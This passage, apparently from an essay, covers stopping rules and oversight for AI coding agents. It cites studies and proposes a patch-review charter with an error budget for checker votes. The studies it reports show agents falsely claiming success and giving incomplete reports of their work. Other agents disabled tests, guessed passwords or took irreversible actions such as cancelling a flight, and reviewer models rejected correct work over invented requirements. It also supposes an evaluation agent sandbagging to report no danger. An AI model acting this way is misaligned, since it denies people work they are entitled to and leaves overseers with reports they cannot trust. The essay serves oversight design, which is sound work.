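The working agent has read the files and seen its attempts fail, while a checker arrives later and sees less. In *Knowing When to Stop: The Evidence-Action Gap in Coding Agents*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted faults, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change, in the environments of solvable repair tasks. In 98.6 percent of runs that needed outside help, the agent collected enough evidence to recognize that need, after seven or eight steps on average.

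Agents usually carried on after that point. They made another 39 tool calls on average, and a third of the agents used the whole budget of 80 steps.

Agents also stop too soon even when they have seen the relevant evidence. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested agents that kept building on their own code. The agent reported completion and named no shortcoming in 52 percent of failed steps and 73 percent of successful ones, so such a report was only 1.4 times as likely after success as after failure. In many failures, the agent had seen signs of the defect and explained them away.

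Because the working agent knows the task best, the loop should let it propose stopping and attach its evidence. That knowledge is a weaker reason to let the agent make the decision itself.

### Checking costs time and money

Rajasekaran's three-role system at Anthropic was expensive. He argues that every part of such a system is based on an assumption about what the model cannot do, and that developers should retest these assumptions as models improve. When he tried cutting many parts at once, he could not tell which ones mattered, so he switched to removing them one at a time.

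A checker also becomes less useful as the agent improves. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models review short Python and Java programs. When the models gave only a verdict, they wrongly accepted 1.0 percent of faulty programs and wrongly rejected 3.7 percent of correct ones. At those rates, if 10 programs in 100 are faulty, a checker will reject about 10 faulty programs and 3 correct ones. If only 1 in 100 is faulty, it will reject that one and about 4 correct ones, so most of its objections will be wrong.

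This objection holds for work where a mistake does little harm, but not where one missed fault would do more harm than several false alarms. Some checks also cost very little, such as Liu's fixed program, which added about a quarter of a cent per run.

### Some reviewers never approve

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models a specification for computer hardware and one design that either met it or contained a bug. Eleven of the models accepted at most 3.5 percent of the buggy designs. But the models also rejected correct designs, at rates from 2 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59 percent for GPT-4.1. A loop that needed GPT-4.1's approval would often keep revising work that was already correct.

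Asking the same reviewer again hardly helps. Mahmud had each of three models vote five times on every design, and the five votes were identical for 93 to 94 percent of the designs.

AI reviewers often reject good work because they invent requirements. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models that rejected correct code for handling extreme cases badly or running slowly, although the requirement mentioned neither. Part of the problem is how developers prompt the models. When Mahmud had GPT-4.1 give reasons before its verdict, accuracy rose from 70 to 86 percent. Telling models to trace the logic did not help if they still had to give the verdict first.

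A reviewer that keeps rejecting work is sometimes right, too. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit of the benchmark's labels, so some rejections that looked false were correct. It makes sense to test a reviewer on known good work before giving it a veto, and to make it cite a written requirement for each objection. The agent can then appeal to a person.

### Better models may need less scaffolding

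Rajasekaran's evaluator became unnecessary for some tasks when a stronger model arrived. But an agent that is better at doing tasks is not reliably better at recognizing when it shouldn't act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks. In one version the agent should act, and in the other a small change means it should refuse or ask, for example because a file is dated 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

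Across 17 models, agents handled 80.6 percent of the first kind correctly and 59.1 percent of the second. The best model got both versions right in 59.5 percent of pairs. Agents were no more likely to hold back on tasks that would change something than on tasks that only involved getting information.

Models newer than these may do better. Later Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than earlier ones, by 13 and 22 points respectively. However, later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back. A developer should therefore measure a new model on the task in question before dropping a checker, rather than rely on a higher general ability score.

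### Five conditions for self-stopping

These concessions suggest that an agent may accept its own work when:

- a mistake would do little harm
- somebody can undo the result
- somebody can check it cheaply later
- success is visible in the work itself
- neither the agent nor its operator gains by stopping early.

The list is a proposal, and some parts have better evidence than others. The condition about visible success has the most direct support, because Park and Choi's judge made no errors when it could check success in the files. However, the agent still approved useless changes of its own. The condition about gain rests on the analogy with trial sponsors.

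The working agent should not be allowed to stop on its own just because a task is easy. Advani found that agents falsely claimed success more often on easier tasks, where they tended to declare completion after very little exploration.

Applied to four kinds of work, the conditions give different answers:

| | Formatting fix | Literature search | Security patch | Safety evaluation of a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
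| Harm from a mistake | Very low | Depends on use | High | High |
| Can somebody undo it? | Yes | Usually | The code, but not a theft | Not after a harmful release |
| Cheap later check? | Yes | By sampling | Only in part | Rarely |
| Success visible? | Yes | No | In part | No |
| Gain from stopping early? | Little | Saves effort | Closes an urgent case | A favourable result |
| Who accepts the work | The agent | The agent or a second reader | Somebody outside the loop | An outside evaluator |

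In Python, indentation affects what a program does, so a simple script should check that the formatting fix changed only the layout. Once that check passes, the agent can stop without asking anyone.

An agent gathering background reading can also decide when it has enough, because a reader who notices a gap can ask it to search again. If the review will guide medical treatment, a second reader should check a sample of the rejected papers before the agent stops.

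The agent can test a security patch by rerunning the reported attack and showing that it now fails, but it is harder to show that no other route reaches the same flaw. If another route exists, attackers could steal data while everyone thinks the flaw is closed, and the company could not recover that data by withdrawing the patch later.

The safety evaluation is the clearest case for not letting the agent decide when to stop. Suppose an agent tests whether a new model can break into computer networks. If it gives up after a few weak attempts, it will report that it found no dangerous ability, the same result that a thorough test of a harmless model would produce. The developer wants that result, and the agent may run on the developer's own model. An outside evaluator should set the amount of testing beforehand and decide whether the agent has completed it.

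### Different reasons need different rules

The conditions above concern success, where an agent that cannot meet them needs outside confirmation. The other reasons for stopping call for different rules.

Anyone, including the working agent, should be able to halt a loop to prevent harm. The FDA warns that repeated checks for harm can produce false alarms, so a halt should be provisional, and someone else should decide whether to resume.

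Irreversible actions also need a block outside the agent, because even an agent that is allowed to halt may notice the danger too late. In one task that Liu and colleagues built, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer five million dollars and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

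**Futility.** The agent should be free to report that it is stuck, subject to review. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving eight models a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. Agents could already end a run by marking the work as unverified, but the explicit option made a large difference when only outside help could restore progress:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
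|---|---|---|
| Runs that used up the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The unsafe requests included guessing passwords and disabling the tests that the agent was supposed to pass. Letting agents report that they can't finish a task therefore seems to prevent unsafe requests as well as wasted effort.

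The experiment also shows why somebody should review these reports. In ten runs, the agent handed over an empty patch even though the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Agents described their own progress incompletely in 35.7 percent of their reports about lasting faults, so the next person might not know what they had already changed or tested. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, used the tool in only 19.7 percent of runs with such faults. In a separate test, software that reminded it of the accumulated evidence raised its handover rate from 16.3 to 42.5 percent. All these faults lay in the environment, so the results are weaker evidence about agents that cannot solve the problem itself.

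When time or money runs out, the software should label the work unfinished and record which checks it has passed. The agent cannot be relied on to do this, since *Multi-step SWE* found that 19 percent of failed steps ended without a final report. Only 3 percent of failed steps ended with a report that gave the time budget as the reason, so a loop that checks for failure only when the budget runs out will miss most failures.

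### A charter for a security patch

Suppose a company uses an agent to repair a flaw that lets attackers read private files on its servers. Nobody has tested the following charter as a whole. The last column shows which ideas are borrowed from clinical trials and which have some experimental support.

| Clause | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees what | The agent sees the code, the report of the flaw and the ordinary tests. The checkers see the requirements, the patch and the recorded results. Only the checking software can read a reserve set of attacks. After each look, the agent learns which requirement it failed. | Analogy with confidential interim results. Park and Choi tried withholding scores in three short runs. |
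| Schedule of looks | The agent chooses when to submit, up to five times. Every submission uses one look, even if the patch is unchanged. A further series needs the security chief's approval and a new error budget. | Analogy with planned interim analyses. |
| Evidence required | The reported attack works on the old code and fails on the new. The reserve attacks fail, and the ordinary tests pass. Software outside the agent's control records the results. All checkers approve: three at each of the first two looks, two at each later one. | Liu tested fixed checks on recorded evidence, in synthetic tasks. The voting schedule is untested. |
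| Who recommends | The checkers recommend acceptance or revision, citing a requirement for each objection. The agent may report that it is stuck, listing what it has changed, tested and left undone. | The checkers' role is an analogy with a monitoring committee. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested reports of being stuck. |
| Who decides | A release manager who did not request the patch makes the final decision, and may refuse a recommended patch. Anyone may halt the loop for harm, but only the manager may restart it. | Analogy with trials. |
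| Override | Before releasing a patch without a recommendation, the manager records the reason, the votes and the failed requirements. The security chief reviews the decision within a week. | Analogy with the written reasons that the FDA asks committees to give. |
| Loss of funding | The company sets aside money at the start for a handover and a temporary defence, such as switching off the affected feature. If it ends the work early, it labels the patch unfinished, states why, and tells the people who depend on it. | Analogy with proposals for trials that sponsors abandon. |

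The manager's independence is the weakest part of this arrangement, because the manager works for the company that wants the case closed. A trial's final decision similarly rests with its sponsor. Although the override clause only records a bad decision and cannot prevent it, the clause is still worth having because an imperfect patch may be better than none while attackers are using the flaw.

### Spending a 5 percent error budget

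The charter's vote counts come from an error budget modelled on the alpha spending used in trials. If every version the agent submits is invalid, the company wants no more than a 5 percent chance of accepting one at any of the five looks. It divides that 5 percent among the looks in advance.

If each checker wrongly accepts 10 percent of invalid patches and the votes are independent, the chance that n checkers all do so is 0.1ⁿ. Two votes give 1 percent, which is too high for the first two looks, so those need three. Each checker also wrongly rejects 10 percent of valid patches, so a valid patch passes n votes with probability 0.9ⁿ:

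| Look | Error allowed | Approvals needed | Invalid patch passes | Valid patch passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3 | 0.1% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 3 | 0.1% | 73% |
| 3 | 1% | 2 | 1% | 81% |
| 4 | 1% | 2 | 1% | 81% |
| 5 | 2% | 2 | 1% | 81% |

The risks for invalid patches add up to 3.2 percent. This total is an upper limit even if the verdicts at different looks are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. But the 10 percent rate has to hold for every version, including those the agent has rewritten to answer the checkers' objections.

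The split may not need to be strictest at the first look. Trials start strict because early results rest on few patients, but a checker can examine the first patch as fully as the fifth. Patches accepted late may deserve more suspicion, because the agent tends to solve the easy problems early. Allowing 1 percent at every look would also stay within the total and would need only two approvals each time. That seems the better default unless a company has evidence that its early patches are harder to judge.

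### How correlated votes break the guarantee

The calculation assumes that the votes within each look are independent. The stopping method of Wu and colleagues, the tested method most similar to this budget, relies on the same assumption.

The formula from Gorbett and colleagues covers two judges. To extend it to n checkers, suppose that in a fraction ρ of cases they all share one judgment, and that otherwise they vote independently. The correlation between any two votes is then ρ, and if each checker wrongly accepts a share p of invalid patches,

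P(all n accept an invalid patch) = ρp + (1 − ρ)pⁿ.

With p at 10 percent, the charter's risks become:

| Correlation ρ | Three approvals | Two approvals | Upper limit over five looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| 0.21 | 2.2% | 2.9% | 13% |
| 0.56 | 5.6% | 6.0% | 29% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models chose the better of two answers. The average correlation between errors was 0.21 for ten judges based on smaller open models and 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, even though those three come from different companies. The three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judging patches is a different task, so the correlation there could be higher or lower. If it were 0.56, the risk at each look could never fall below ρp,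 or 5.6 percent, however many votes were added, so a single look would use more than the entire 5 percent.

Agreement among many models can mislead in practice as well. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the verdict was right 90.9 percent of the time when all nine models agreed. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time.

A company can avoid the assumption by measuring how often its checkers unanimously accept patches it knows are invalid. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.5 percent, it would have to test the checkers on about 600 such patches without their unanimously accepting any. For a limit of 1 percent, about 300 patches would be enough.

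A single, more accurate checker could also replace several votes. At the 1.0 percent false acceptance rate that Farrag measured, one vote at each of five looks would keep the total risk of false acceptance within 5 percent, no matter how correlated the checker's errors were across looks. A valid patch would pass each look 96 percent of the time.

But that rate comes from short programs with planted defects, and real faults can be harder to spot. On the same 42 hardware designs, the models that Mahmud tested missed 1.8 percent of artificial bugs and 5.6 percent of real bugs made by AI models. A company that tests its checkers should therefore use patches that agents actually got wrong.
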